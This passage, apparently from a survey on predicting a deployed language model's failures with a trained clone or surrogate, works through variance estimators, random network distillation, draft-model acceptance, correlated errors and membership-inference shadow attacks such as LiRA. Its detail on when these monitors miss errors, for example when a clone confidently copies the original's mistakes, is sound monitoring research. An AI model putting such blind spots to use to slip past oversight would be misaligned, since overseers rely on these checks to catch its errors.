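Here k(x, X) lists the similarities between the new input and each logged input, K holds the similarities among the logged inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the amount of random noise in the original's outputs. The original's logged outputs do not appear in the formula, so once the operator has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the variance depends only on the new input and the logged inputs.

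The smallest possible case has one record, at x = 0, with no noise. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the bandwidth ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With ℓ = 1, the similarity between x and the record is exp(−x²/2), and the formula reduces to

σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)

The clone's variance is 0 at the record, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, close to the maximum of 1. These variances are the same whether the irrigation controller pours the right amount at every level of dryness or always pours a litre too much. With the faulty controller, the clone is most certain at x = 0, where the record shows the controller pouring a litre too much.

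The variance depends heavily on the bandwidth, which is an assumption. With the same log, setting ℓ = 4 lowers the variance at a distance of 2 from 0.98 to 0.22. Distance is also hard to define for sentences or camera images. Deep kernel learning, one of the methods that Charpentier and colleagues compare, uses a neural network to turn each input into a list of numbers and applies the Gaussian process to those. If the network gives an unusual input nearly the same numbers as a common one, the variance will be low for both. Robot policies can include a variance estimate of this kind. For language models, evidential scores are a related single-pass method that treats a model's raw outputs as amounts of evidence.

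### Imitation error

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the variance with an error that the operator can measure directly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed it to reward game-playing agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. They created a target network f with random weights, left it untrained, and trained a second network f̂ to predict its output on everything the agent had seen. The score for a new input is

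‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Predictions tend to be worse on inputs unlike the training data, so a high score suggests that an input is new. In a small test on handwritten digits, researchers trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of images of one other digit. The more images of that digit the predictor was trained on, the lower its error on further images of it.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little similar data, randomness in the target, a predictor that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first cause indicates that an input is new. Random network distillation (RND) avoids randomness and an inadequate predictor because the target always gives the same output for the same input and the predictor can have the same architecture as the target.

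The garden centre could apply this idea in two ways. If it follows the original method, with a random network as the target, the score measures only whether a question resembles those in the log, regardless of how the assistant answers. Alternatively, it could use the assistant as the target and score how badly the clone predicted the assistant's answer, for example by −log₂ q, where q is the probability the clone gave that answer. All four causes would then affect the score. Questions about begonias would score 1 bit every time, however long the log grew, because the assistant answers them at random.

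RND can also miss unfamiliar inputs, and Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, explain why. They trained standard RND on points arranged in a ring. The hole in the middle contained no data, but its scores overlapped with those on the ring, because the predictor extrapolated the target accurately across the gap. They then analysed very wide networks, for which the behaviour of the target reduces to a kernel kₜ and that of the predictor to another kernel Θ. The score becomes

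kₜ(x, x) − 2A kₜ(X, x) + A Kₜ Aᵀ, with A = Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) + λI]⁻¹

where Kₜ holds the target kernel's values among the training inputs, λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined, and A contains the weights with which the predictor combines known target values to guess an unknown one. If both kernels are the same and λ is zero, this is exactly the Gaussian-process variance without noise.

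If both kernels are Gaussian with a bandwidth of 4, the score at a distance of 2 from the single record is only 0.22, because the target varies so gently that the predictor can approximate it far from the record. If the predictor keeps its bandwidth of 4 but the target's is 1, the score at the same place is 1.54. Jeong and colleagues therefore replaced the random network with a set of random cosine waves whose bandwidth they could choose. On 18 datasets of simulated running and hopping, agents that used the new score to avoid unfamiliar actions averaged 87.8 points, compared with 82.5 for standard RND. The agents learned better with the new score, but this does not show that it predicts a deployed policy's failures.

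A narrow bandwidth has its own drawback, because irrelevant variation can then make everything look new. If ten features of the input vary irrelevantly, each with a standard deviation equal to the bandwidth, the average similarity between two observations of the same situation is 0.004, according to the formula that Jeong and colleagues derive. Differences in customers' spelling and politeness, for example, could make questions about a familiar plant look new.

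Low error on unfamiliar inputs is a problem only if the operator wants to detect unfamiliar inputs. When the target is the assistant, low error on a kind of question the clone had never seen means that the clone predicted the assistant correctly, whether or not the assistant's answer was good.

### The original's own error

All of these estimators concern the original's output. To relate them to failure, let f(x) be the original's output, y\*(x) the correct output, and d(x) the difference between them:

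y\*(x) = f(x) + d(x)

For the controller that pours a litre too much, d(x) is −1 everywhere. When outputs are categories, such as "daily" or "weekly", d(x) can record whether the original is right.

The clone's training data are pairs of x and f(x). Suppose the head gardener decides that plants need half as much water as she used to think. Every y\*(x) changes, and so does every d(x). But the log doesn't change, so anything calculated from it alone is the same under both standards, including every variance or entropy computed from clones trained on it.

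The two parts affect the clone's accuracy separately. If s²(x) is the clone's variance and the operator uses its mean prediction as a guess at the correct output, the expected squared error is s²(x) + d(x)². In the example with one record, at a distance of 0.5, that is 0.22 + 1 = 1.22 for the faulty controller. More records nearby would shrink the 0.22 towards zero without changing the 1. The alarm is supposed to track the controller's own squared error, which is 1 throughout.

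Cui and Pei prove a corresponding result for linear regression. The clone's expected squared error against the truth is the sum of the original's own squared error, a variance caused by noise in the original's outputs, and noise in the true values. Disagreement among clones reflects only the variance term. They also found that when the original was a straight line fitted to noisy data, clones trained on resampled versions of its outputs all recovered that line, while models trained on resampled versions of the data disagreed with one another. The disagreement among the models trained on the data indicated how uncertain the original's fit was, and the original's outputs did not contain that information.

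Statisticians who work with computer simulations have made this separation for decades. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) describes a real measurement as the sum of a scaled simulator output, the discrepancy between simulator and reality, and measurement error. It models the simulator's output and the discrepancy with separate Gaussian processes. Extra simulator runs reduce uncertainty about the simulator's output, but learning about the discrepancy requires measurements of the real system. For the garden centre, the equivalent measurements are answers the head gardener has graded.

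The clone's variance can still correlate with the size of d(x) if the log and the assistant's training data both happen to contain little about the same plants.

### Evidence from draft models

Engineers have tested whether a small model's uncertainty predicts its mismatch with a large one on an enormous scale, because they use small models to speed up large ones. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens (words or parts of words), and a large target model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. If the target gives a proposed token probability p and the draft gave it probability q, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) notes that the overall chance of acceptance is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, which equals their overlap, Σ min(pᵢ,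 qᵢ). The acceptance rate therefore directly measures how well the draft imitates the target.

The draft's uncertainty predicts acceptance well. In *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, Le, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a draft model for Llama-3.1-8B on text it had not seen in training. The target accepted 95.6% of proposals when the draft gave its top token a probability of at least 90%, about 52% when that probability was between 50% and 60%, and 7.3% when it was lowest. *D^2SD* (2026) reports that a draft's confidence was well calibrated to its acceptance rate on school mathematics problems. In practice, entropy works as well as top-token confidence. In *Draft Model Knows When to Stop*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the draft's entropy to decide how many tokens to propose at a time, which was up to 22% faster than proposing a fixed number. *AdaEDL* (2024) uses the entropy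 to calculate a lower bound on the chance of acceptance.

The measurements by Le and colleagues also show the two signals mixed together. The draft was uncertain on 62.1% of the tokens that the target rejected. In about 70% of those cases the target still favoured one token, so the draft was missing something it could have learned. In the other 30% the target was uncertain too. The draft's confidence was equally low in both situations, so confidence alone could not separate them. We would expect this ambiguity from Zucchet and Linderman's equation. The draft was not uncertain on the remaining 38% of rejected tokens, so an alarm based on its confidence would have missed them.

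Since the overlap depends on both models' predictions, the target's uncertainty also affects acceptance. Across ten benchmarks, *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found correlations of about −0.85 between the target's average entropy and acceptance for each of three draft models. But in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026), casual chat had both the highest target entropy and the highest acceptance of the four kinds of text tested. Mathematics had lower entropy and the lowest acceptance, which the study attributes to the draft's weaker arithmetic. *TapOut* (2025) also found that a draft's entropy on accepted tokens was much lower for programming questions than for others, so one threshold does not suit every topic.

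How an operator measures mismatch also affects the result. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) varied the randomness with which a pair of models wrote solutions to mathematics problems. As randomness increased, agreement on the most likely token fell from 0.917 to 0.836, while expected acceptance fell only from 0.927 to 0.915. Near-ties explain the difference. Suppose the original gives a 51% probability to watering begonias daily and 49% to watering them weekly, and the clone gives the reverse. Their most likely answers differ, but their predictions overlap by 98%. Fidelity as defined earlier would count this as a failure of imitation, although the clone has learned the original's behaviour almost perfectly.

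Draft models are an imperfect stand-in for clones. The draft that Le and colleagues studied reads the target's internal states, which an operator who rents the original cannot do. Meng's drafts had no such access and had never trained on the target's outputs, yet the target accepted at least 93% of their numbers and mathematical operators. Rejections were concentrated on words such as "wait" and "however", where the reasoning could continue in several ways. Expected acceptance on those words was 0.79 for a draft from the target's own family of models and 0.44 for one from another family. All these tests also score one token at a time, following text the target has already approved, whereas a clone of the garden centre's assistant has to predict a complete answer from the question alone.

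Acceptance still measures only agreement with the target, so it leaves out d(x). *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) warns that when both models are uncertain, they may favour the same poor token, which the target will then accept. Its proposed method lowers the target's probability for the draft's first choice where both entropies are high and the two models' leading candidates overlap.

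## Why separate models tend to fail on the same inputs

A clone may be uncertain on an input that the original gets wrong because both models' training data lack that kind of input (a shared coverage gap). Or the input may be hard for almost any model (shared difficulty).

### Rare plants and yellow leaves

Pitcher plants are an example of a gap in both models' training data. Few people own them, so the garden centre's customers rarely ask about them. Few people write about them either, so the technology company's training text probably contains little about them. Their rarity makes both the clone uncertain and the original wrong.

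The clone's training data can have different gaps from the original's. Air plants were rare in the log but not in the original's training data, which caused a false alarm. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. Suppose the garden centre starts selling a petunia bred after the assistant's training ended, and within a month the log holds hundreds of questions about it. The assistant treats it as an ordinary petunia and gets the answer wrong every time. The clone learns to predict that wrong answer with confidence, so it raises no alarm. A longer log fills the clone's gaps but not the original's, so an alarm that relies on shared gaps may get worse as the clone gets better.

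Separate models can find the same input difficult even when it is common. Suppose hundreds of customers write that a plant's leaves are turning yellow and ask how often to water it. Overwatering and underwatering can both turn leaves yellow, so the question seldom contains enough information to answer it. The assistant is often wrong, and its answers change with small differences in wording, which makes them hard for the clone to predict. A rival firm's assistant would probably be uncertain too, even though it has never trained on the log.

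Shared difficulty therefore doesn't depend on cloning, which is why an uncloned surrogate such as Llama 2 can help predict GPT-4's failures. Shared coverage gaps do require cloning in practice, because the surrogate has to train on inputs with roughly the same gaps as the original's data, and the log is usually the only such data the operator has. In principle, a model trained on the head gardener's answers to the same questions would have the same gaps, since they come from the questions rather than the answers, but her answers cost money and the assistant's are already in the log. Shared difficulty and shared gaps are also harder to distinguish in large language models, since a plant that hardly appears in any public text will be hard for every company's assistant.

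### How often two versions fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that, because of shared difficulty, separately written versions of a program should not be expected to fail independently, even if the teams writing them never communicate. Engineers were trying to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by taking a majority vote among several such versions. If the versions failed independently, a handful of fairly good ones would make an extremely reliable system.

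Let t(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, when the version is picked at random from all those that teams might have written. For any one input, two independently picked versions both fail with probability t(x) × t(x), or t(x)². Now let the input vary too. Averaged over inputs, a single version fails with probability E[t], and two versions fail together with probability E[t²]. Since the variance of t is E[t²] − (E[t])²,

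P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be (E[t])², where t is the probability that a version fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of t, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose 80% of customers' questions are easy, with t = 0.02, and 20% are hard, with t = 0.5.

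| | Easy questions (80%) | Hard questions (20%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 2% | 50% | 11.6% |
| Both versions fail | 0.04% | 25% | 5.0% |
| Both fail, if failures were independent | | | 1.3% |

The two versions fail together almost four times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one version fails, the question is probably hard, so the other fails 43% of the time, compared with only 7% when the first succeeds.

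Eckhardt and Lee stress that dependence comes from variation in difficulty across inputs, and that a low failure rate does not imply independence. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. A single version then fails on about 0.02% of inputs. Their figures imply that two versions fail together nearly 150 times as often as independence predicts, but that the second fails on only about 3% of the inputs on which the first fails. The 3% figure matters more to an operator who wants to catch failures, since two models' failures can be far from independent and still mostly fall on different inputs.

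Experiments support the basic result. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the best-known one, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Systems that took a majority vote of three versions were still ten times as reliable on average as single versions, though some of those systems were less reliable than some single versions. The formula describes the average over all the versions that teams might write, so an operator with one original and one surrogate has to measure how much that pair's failures overlap.

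A surrogate is also unlikely to come from the same population as the original. It may be a hundredth of the size, with different training data. Littlewood and a colleague, Douglas Miller, extended the model to two versions built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[t_A] E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance can be negative. If the 20% of questions that are hard for the original were all easy for the surrogate, and a different 20% were hard for the surrogate, the two would fail together on only 0.4% of questions. Littlewood and colleagues think it more likely that many of the same inputs are hard for different methods, though fewer than for similar methods. If so, a surrogate built very differently from the original will reveal less about the original's failures.

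Both formulas assume that the two versions fail independently on any given input. A clone violates this assumption because it trains on the original's answers. It copies mistakes that two independent models would not have shared, so it and the original fail together more often than either formula predicts. These extra joint failures don't trigger the alarm when the clone copies the mistake with confidence.

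### Failing together is not being uncertain together

The operator can see when the surrogate is uncertain, but not when it is wrong. The alarm therefore also depends on the assumption that the surrogate's uncertainty, and not only its error rate, rises with t(x). Eckhardt and Lee's derivation doesn't guarantee this.

In the example above, the surrogate's AUROC for predicting the original's failures depends on which questions the surrogate is uncertain about. If it is uncertain on exactly the hard 20%, its AUROC is 0.87. It can't reach 1 because the original gets half of the hard questions right and a few easy ones wrong. If the surrogate is equally confident on every question, its AUROC is 0.5, even though the two models fail together on 5.0% of questions in both cases.

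A model can show little uncertainty on questions it gets wrong, even when it lacks the information needed to answer them. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine random questions from a reading test and withheld the passages that contained the answers. He put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times, with three possible answers in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. A clone trained on those samples would have an entropy below 0.1 bits on those three questions.

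Two models giving the same wrong answer, as in the orchid example, therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be uncertain about the same question, as in the pitcher plant example. An entropy alarm depends on shared uncertainty, but most studies of correlated errors in language models count matching wrong answers.

### Correlated errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study. It compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, averaged across pairs. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%, respectively.

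Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more with each other. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes a strong rival model less useful for exposing the original's mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested that use by choosing one model as the judge and treating its answers as correct. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct.

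These rates don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, since the researchers looked only at questions both had failed. Bradley provides some evidence on that. All 37 models he compared missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult test. Even at a generous error rate of 70% per model, the expected number missed by all 37 would be about 0.02 if their errors were independent. So difficulty varies a great deal between questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's model requires.

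On those 160 questions, which every model got wrong, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from about 23%, the share expected from random choice, to 100%. The models' answers were therefore scattered on some questions and nearly identical on others. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those seven, the test's answer was incorrect or more than one option was right. Part of what looks like shared difficulty is therefore error in the test, and an operator should check the answer key before attributing the failures to the models.

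Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open models of 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation term has the same role as the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is 0.36.

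They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. One used the probability the model gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They set the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same number of claims.

| Source of the verdict | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | Both accept the false claim |
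|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the answers almost entirely because they made fewer errors. Using models from different families also had little effect on the correlation term. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, against 9.8% within them). With another type, shared errors were slightly more common across families. A garden centre that uses a rival assistant to check for disagreements should therefore choose that assistant mainly for its accuracy. The remaining correlation is less of a drawback for an uncertainty alarm, which depends on the same questions being hard for both models.

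Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty identifies the shared errors, which is closer to what an alarm has to do. Among claims that both probes accepted, they gave higher scores to those where at least one probe was near its decision boundary. These scores separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.77 when the probes had trained on the same dataset. On unfamiliar datasets, the detectors they tested reached only 0.64 to 0.66. A detector using one model's activations did as well as one using both models', so the signal does not depend on comparing the two. This is fairly good evidence that models tend to be less sure where they share errors. But the probes needed labelled claims and access to the models' internals, and a clone of a rented assistant has neither.

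Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If a model accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", it must be wrong about one of them. On three of the datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, both models contradicted themselves this way in 30% to 78% of their shared errors. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When both do so, labels are needed to distinguish their shared error from a shared correct answer.

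### Shadow models

Privacy research shows in more detail how confidence on individual examples carries over from one model to another. A shadow model is one that someone trains to resemble a target model in order to infer something about the target. Its usual purpose is membership inference, which means deciding whether the target was trained on a particular example. For example, a nursery might use a shadow model if it suspects that the technology company trained the assistant on the nursery's private care notes.

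In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced a method for inferring whether a target model was trained on a given example. They trained several shadow models on data similar to the target's and recorded how each behaved on examples it had and hadn't been trained on. A classifier trained to distinguish these two kinds of behaviour also worked on the target. The method relies on the premise that similar models trained on similar data behave similarly.

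A simpler attack uses only the target's loss, and classifies an example as training data if the loss is low. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) explains that this can fail because some examples have a low loss, and others a high loss, whether or not the model trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on an image classifier that had trained on half of a set of photographs. The 1% of photographs with the lowest loss were easy to classify even without training on them, and only 48% of them came from the training half, slightly worse than guessing.

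Carlini and colleagues used shadow models to allow for the difficulty of each example. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, has four steps.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the example in their training data and half without.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the example's recorded answer and computes φ = ln(p/(1 − p)).
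3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values of φ from the models that trained on the example, and another to the rest.
4. The attacker computes φ for the target and divides its density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio suggests that the target trained on the example.

Suppose the assistant gives 95% to the answer in the nursery's notes for both tomatoes and a rare fern, so that φ is 2.94 for each. For tomatoes, the shadow models' φ averages 3 whether or not they trained on the notes. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the assistant's confidence is no evidence that it trained on them. For the fern, φ averages 3 for shadow models trained on the notes and 1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ratio is 6.6, which is some evidence that the assistant trained on the notes.

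Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) used a simpler correction in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*. They took the target's score on each example and subtracted the average score of reference models trained on similar data. With loss as the score, this raised the AUROC for detecting membership from 0.68 to 0.73 on small photographs and from 0.54 to 0.65 on credit records. The subtraction can only help if examples that are hard for the reference models tend to be hard for the target, so the improvement is evidence that models can find the same examples hard without having trained on each other's outputs.

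The results in their appendix can be compared directly with Eckhardt and Lee's formula. On photographs that neither model had trained on, the reference model alone was wrong about 8% to 12% of the time, and the target alone was wrong equally often. The target was 74% accurate on the ten-class collection. If the reference model was equally accurate, both were wrong on 14% to 18% of the photographs, compared with 7% if their errors had been independent. The reference model would then have failed on between half and two thirds of the photographs the target got wrong, and on only 11% to 16% of those the target got right.

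Computing loss, however, requires the correct answer, which an operator watching a deployed model doesn't know. Watson and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't require it, the highest probability the model gave to any class. Subtracting the reference model's score then barely changed the AUROC on the ten-class photographs (from 0.629 to 0.635) and lowered it from 0.85 to 0.71 on a hundred-class collection. They attribute the weak results to models that were confidently wrong on photographs they hadn't trained on. So the best evidence that difficulty carries over between models is based on loss, which the garden centre's alarm cannot compute.

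### When the architecture or the data differ

Galichin, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *GLiRA*, found that image classifiers with different architectures differed notably in how strongly they favoured the correct class. A shadow model with the wrong architecture can therefore give a misleading estimate of how the target would behave. To address this, they trained the shadow models on the target's own outputs, which makes them clones. Their attack then beat the best existing attacks in most settings, and its advantage was greatest when the attacker did not know the target's architecture.

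This is some of the most direct evidence that imitation adds something beyond shared difficulty, because it suggests that a clone's confidence on individual inputs is closer to the original's than the confidence of a surrogate not trained to imitate it. But the clones learned from soft outputs, which the garden centre cannot get. Galichin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that shadow models work best when they are at least as complex as the target, whereas a monitoring clone is usually much smaller than its target to save compute.

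Different training data cause similar trouble. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that shadow models require data from a distribution similar to the target's training set, which the makers of commercial models rarely publish. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes a way around this, which is to train the reference model on text generated by the target, again making it a kind of clone. Even with similar data, the correction is imperfect. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found that the correction greatly raised the scores of some hard examples that the target had not trained on. This happens when the reference models do even worse on an example than the target does, which makes the target's mediocre performance look like memorization.

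### Why detecting membership is different from predicting failure

For years, the cost of training reference models kept researchers from testing the strongest membership inference attacks on larger language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models for each target, the LiRA attack clearly beat chance, but its AUROC never reached 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. AUROC didn't change steadily with model size. It rounded to 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.55 for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference.

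The attack measures how far the target's behaviour departs from that of models that did not train on the example. It uses the shadow models to remove the difficulty that all the models share, which is what a failure alarm relies on. These figures therefore don't indicate how well or badly a clone can predict failures. If an original had memorised nothing, the attack would do no better than chance, even if the shadow models identified every question that the original found hard.

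The attack's success depends heavily on how the target was trained. When Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained a model for one pass over a full dataset, the AUROC was 0.62. When they trained the same architecture for two passes over half of the data, it rose to 0.74, because the model had seen each example twice. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data, a standard sign of overfitting. Success at membership inference doesn't carry over even to related privacy problems. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect that an example was in the training data and how easily one could extract its text from the model.

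Finally, the attack compares the target's output with the recorded answer, so its score doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. Suppose the nursery had mistakenly written that orchids need water every day, and the assistant memorised the note. The assistant would be much more confident in "daily" than shadow models that had never trained on the note, and the attack would correctly conclude that the note was in the training data.

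## Evidence from language models answering questions

If the same questions are hard for different language models, one model's confidence should help predict another's mistakes. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in 2023 on up to 250 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice question sets, which covered subjects including law, medicine, physics and popular misconceptions.

### Confidence from a model that ignores the answer

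The researchers measured confidence in each of GPT-4's answers by the probability that Llama 2, which had not been trained to imitate GPT-4, assigned to its own answer to the same question. They used the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, which got 58.8% of the questions right, compared with 73.5% for GPT-4.

Using Llama 2's probability in place of GPT-4's stated confidence raised the AUC (the average selective accuracy) from 80.5% to 82.1%. It helped on nine of the 12 datasets. The AUROC rose only from about 0.65 to 0.66, so the two measures were similarly weak predictors of GPT-4's mistakes.

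The surrogate, Llama 2, was worse at predicting the mistakes of more accurate originals. Its probabilities predicted its own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.74, GPT-3.5's with 0.71, Claude 1.3's with 0.67 and GPT-4's with 0.66. This is discouraging for an operator who wants a small model to monitor a much stronger one, though the trend is based on a few models that are now old.

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute their results to the same questions being difficult for different models. The correlation between whether the large Llama 2 got a question right and whether GPT-4 did was 0.39. It was only 0.19 for a smaller Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, which was a worse surrogate. Together with the models' average accuracies, these correlations imply that the large Llama 2 was wrong on roughly 73% of the questions GPT-4 got wrong and 30% of those GPT-4 got right. The smaller one was wrong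 on nearly as many of the questions GPT-4 got wrong (about 69%), but on many more of those GPT-4 got right (about 47%).

The researchers got better results by mixing the two confidences:

combined confidence = (1 − α) × GPT-4's stated confidence + α × Llama 2's probability

With α at 0.4, the AUC rose to 83.4% and the AUROC to 0.70. With α at only 0.001, they were almost as high, at 83.0% and 0.69. Suppose GPT-4 states a confidence of 0.9 on both the tomato and pitcher plant questions, while Llama 2 gives its own answers 0.95 and 0.40. With α at 0.001, the combined confidences are 0.90005 and 0.89950. The surrogate barely changes either number, but it ranks the tomato question above the pitcher plant question. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across all 12 datasets, so there were many ties to break. Much of the surrogate's benefit therefore came from the coarseness of GPT-4's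 stated confidence, and a newer model's might be less coarse.

Llama 2 was least useful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Its AUROC there was under 0.55, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's stated confidence. Two models trained on similar public text may well have learned the same misconceptions, and a surrogate that is confident in a misconception gives no warning of the error.

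### Scoring the answer that the original gave

High confidence from Llama 2 counts in favour of GPT-4's answer even when Llama 2 would have answered differently. Cui and colleagues' method, DisAAD (distribution-aligned adversarial distillation), instead feeds a clone the answer that the original model gave.

To collect the training data, the researchers sampled 15 answers to each prompt, one with almost no randomness and 14 with more. They discarded answers that were too short or repetitive, then kept the least random answer and the nine others closest to it in meaning. The clone started as a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers froze its existing weights and trained a small set of added ones, which takes far less memory than retraining the whole model.

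The training loss has two parts. The first, the token loss, is the cross-entropy loss for hard outputs, averaged over the words in the original's answers. The second comes from a discriminator, another network that reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability D that the original wrote the answer. For each answer the clone writes, this loss is −log D, which is 2.3 when D is 10% and 0.7 when D is 50%. The two networks train in turn, with two updates to the discriminator for every update to the clone.

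By the end, the discriminator's confidence differed by only about 0.005 between the two models' answers. But the researchers built the discriminator from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A stronger one might still have told the answers apart, so the small difference is limited evidence of fidelity.

To score a new answer, the researchers start from the raw scores that the clone gives the possible words at each position. Ordinary probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Evidential scoring also uses their size. If αₖ is the raw score of the kth most likely word (or zero if the score is negative) and α₀ is the sum of the top K scores, then

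AU = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. AU is high when the candidates have similar scores, and EU is high when all the scores are low. Cui and colleagues multiply the two at each position and average the result over the most uncertain 20% of positions.

For example, suppose the clone has two candidates for the next word, with raw scores of 12 and 10 in one answer and 4 and 2 in another. The probabilities are 88% and 12% in both cases, so the entropy is the same. But EU is 0.08 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, while AU is 0.67 and 0.56. Multiplying EU by AU gives 0.06 and 0.14, so the second case counts as about two and a half times as uncertain.

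The formula has no term for the word the original wrote, so that word affects the score only by changing what the clone expects next. If the original writes "daily" where the clone was sure of "weekly", the score at that word stays low. The disagreement raises later scores only if it makes the clone less certain about the rest of the sentence.

The researchers tested the clones on 800 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and TriviaQA (general trivia). The AUROCs were as follows.

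| Original | TruthfulQA | BioASQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

For GPT-4, the clone averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the best of five methods that sample ten answers and measure how much they vary. The clone also needed much less computation per question. But semantic entropy did slightly better than the clone for Llama 2 on TriviaQA. The comparison left out stated confidence, which had roughly matched the surrogate in 2023.

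Llama 2 and Qwen3 are open models, so the researchers could also compute uncertainty from the originals' raw scores. On TriviaQA, Qwen3's raw scores reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the clone. The clone had the higher AUROC in the other five comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, as with Llama 2 on TruthfulQA (0.80 to 0.72). This would be odd if the clone were useful only for reproducing the original's uncertainty, so it probably contributes information of its own about which answers are doubtful.

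### How much cloning added

Cui and colleagues checked this directly on TruthfulQA by scoring the originals' answers with the same small Llama 3 before any cloning. The table also includes their results for the clone with ordinary entropy in place of the evidential score.

| Original | Uncloned, evidential score | Cloned, evidential score | Cloned, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
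| Qwen3-32B | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4 | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.737 |

Cloning helped all three times, but only by 0.02 to 0.03. The uncloned model already had about 90% or more of the clone's advantage over chance. The gains are also not much larger than the error margins on the clones' results, which are 0.011 for Llama 2, 0.023 for Qwen3 and 0.028 for GPT-4. Cloning probably has some effect, since all three gains are in the same direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

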